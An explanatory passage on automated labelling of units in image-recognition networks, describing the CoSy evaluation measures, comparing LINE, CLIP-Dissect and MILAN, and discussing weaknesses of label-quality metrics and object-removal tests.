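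Confirming a label requires only that its unit responds to pictures of it, even if the unit responds to nearly everything else too. Dalal and colleagues therefore used the remaining pictures to compare each unit's activations for its label with its activations for all other labels. For 19 of the 20 confirmed labels, all except "building", the label's own pictures produced significantly higher activations. The 19 included "central reservation", although 85 per cent of the other pictures also activated its unit.

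The confirmed labels may be weaker than they look. According to the paper, a picture counts as activating a unit only if it reaches 80 per cent of the unit's maximum activation, a threshold of 8.72 for the crosswalk unit. If 43 of the 47 crosswalk pictures in the final test reached that threshold, as reported, the average activation across all 47 would be about 8.0 or more, but the paper gives an average of 4.17. The reported percentages probably include every picture that activated the unit at all.

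### Testing a label on generated images

Search engines return few useful pictures for unusual labels. CoSy, short for "concept synthesis", has an image generator make them instead. It then compares the unit's activations for these pictures, $A_t$, with its activations for ordinary photographs, $A_0$, in two ways. The first is the AUC, the share of all pairs in which the generated picture activates the unit more than the photograph:

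$$\text{AUC}=\frac{1}{|A_0|\,|A_t|}\sum_{a\in A_0}\sum_{b\in A_t}\mathbf{1}[a<b].$$

The second is the difference between the two averages, divided by the standard deviation of the photographs' activations. Suppose four photographs produce activations of 0, 1, 2 and 6, and three generated pictures produce 5, 7 and 9. The generated picture has the higher activation in 11 of the 12 pairs, so the AUC is 0.92, and the averages differ by about 2.1 standard deviations. A label unrelated to the unit would have an AUC of about 0.5.

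Zaigrajew and colleagues used CoSy to compare labelling methods on 100 units from each of six networks. They also used another model, SigLIP, to predict from the label alone each unit's activations on a whole dataset of photographs, and correlated the predictions with the actual values.

| Method | Average AUC | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 0.047 |
| LINE without the loop, using only the starting names | 0.90 | 0.045 |
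| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 0.024 |

LINE does best on both measures, but most of its advantage over CLIP-Dissect remains without the loop. The language model supplied the winning label for only a quarter of the units on average. LINE uses the same image generator as the test, but this explains little of the difference, because its AUC fell only to 0.93 with a different generator.

The labels also look much better in the AUC column than in the correlation column. An AUC of 0.95 means that a picture of the named concept activates the unit more than a random photograph does about 95 per cent of the time, but with a correlation of 0.047, the label accounts for only about 0.2 per cent of the variation in the unit's activation. The correlations are too low to show that LINE's labels fit the whole range of activations, although Zaigrajew and colleagues take its high rank on this measure as a sign that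 they do. SigLIP's rough predictions may explain part of the gap between the two measures.

### Measures that reward the wrong label

A measure of label quality can be faulty, as the crowd workers' measure was. Zaigrajew and colleagues report that neither of CoSy's two measures passes all the sanity checks by Oikarinen and colleagues.

CoSy can give high scores to labels that are too narrow. Generated pictures of dogs would activate the invented pet unit from the earlier section more than almost any random photograph would, and so would generated pictures of cats. "Dog", "cat" and "pet" would therefore all have an AUC close to 1, although only "pet" is right. The crowd workers' measure has the opposite fault, as it cannot distinguish "pet" from "animal". Using both measures would catch labels that are too narrow or too broad, but neither would show how the unit responds in the middle of its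 range.

Another test is to remove the object a unit is named for from a photograph and measure the activation again. Zaigrajew and colleagues tried this with an image-editing model. When it removed a volcano or a steam train, the activation of the unit with that label dropped almost to zero. This is direct evidence of sensitivity, which pictures of the concept alone do not provide. But the editing model sometimes left the object in place or changed other things, and differences in resolution alone could lower the activation, so a person still had to inspect the results. The paper gives no overall success rate.

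### What automation changes

The clearest gain is that people do less work. CLIP-Dissect labelled all the units in five layers of a ResNet-50 in under four minutes, while MILAN took 55 minutes. LINE needs more computation, 88 per cent of it for generating images, but hardly any human time.

Automation also removes differences between viewers, which were large in the BERT experiment. A program with fixed settings applies the same standard to every unit, so researchers can compare thousands of them. But its errors are systematic. MILAN was trained on crowd workers' descriptions and can repeat their habits, and CLIP-Dissect may do badly on subjects that CLIP handles poorly, such as astronomical images.

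Even a better model can describe only the images it is given. With a probe dataset of 50,000 images, MILAN uses the top 0.03 per cent, GPT-5.4 the top 0.04 per cent and CLIP-Dissect the top 0.2 per cent. In ResNet-50, images this high in the ranking account for only a small part of a unit's impact on the network. All three miss a second preference that starts further down the ranking. If two things appear together in every top image, a model has no more basis than a person for choosing between them.

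LINE can generate pictures that no dataset contains, but it too searches for the concept with the highest activation. Its scoreboard keeps some of what the final label leaves out, such as the pool table's score of 0.88. Zaigrajew and colleagues found that combining several concepts from the scoreboard into one description could improve the results.
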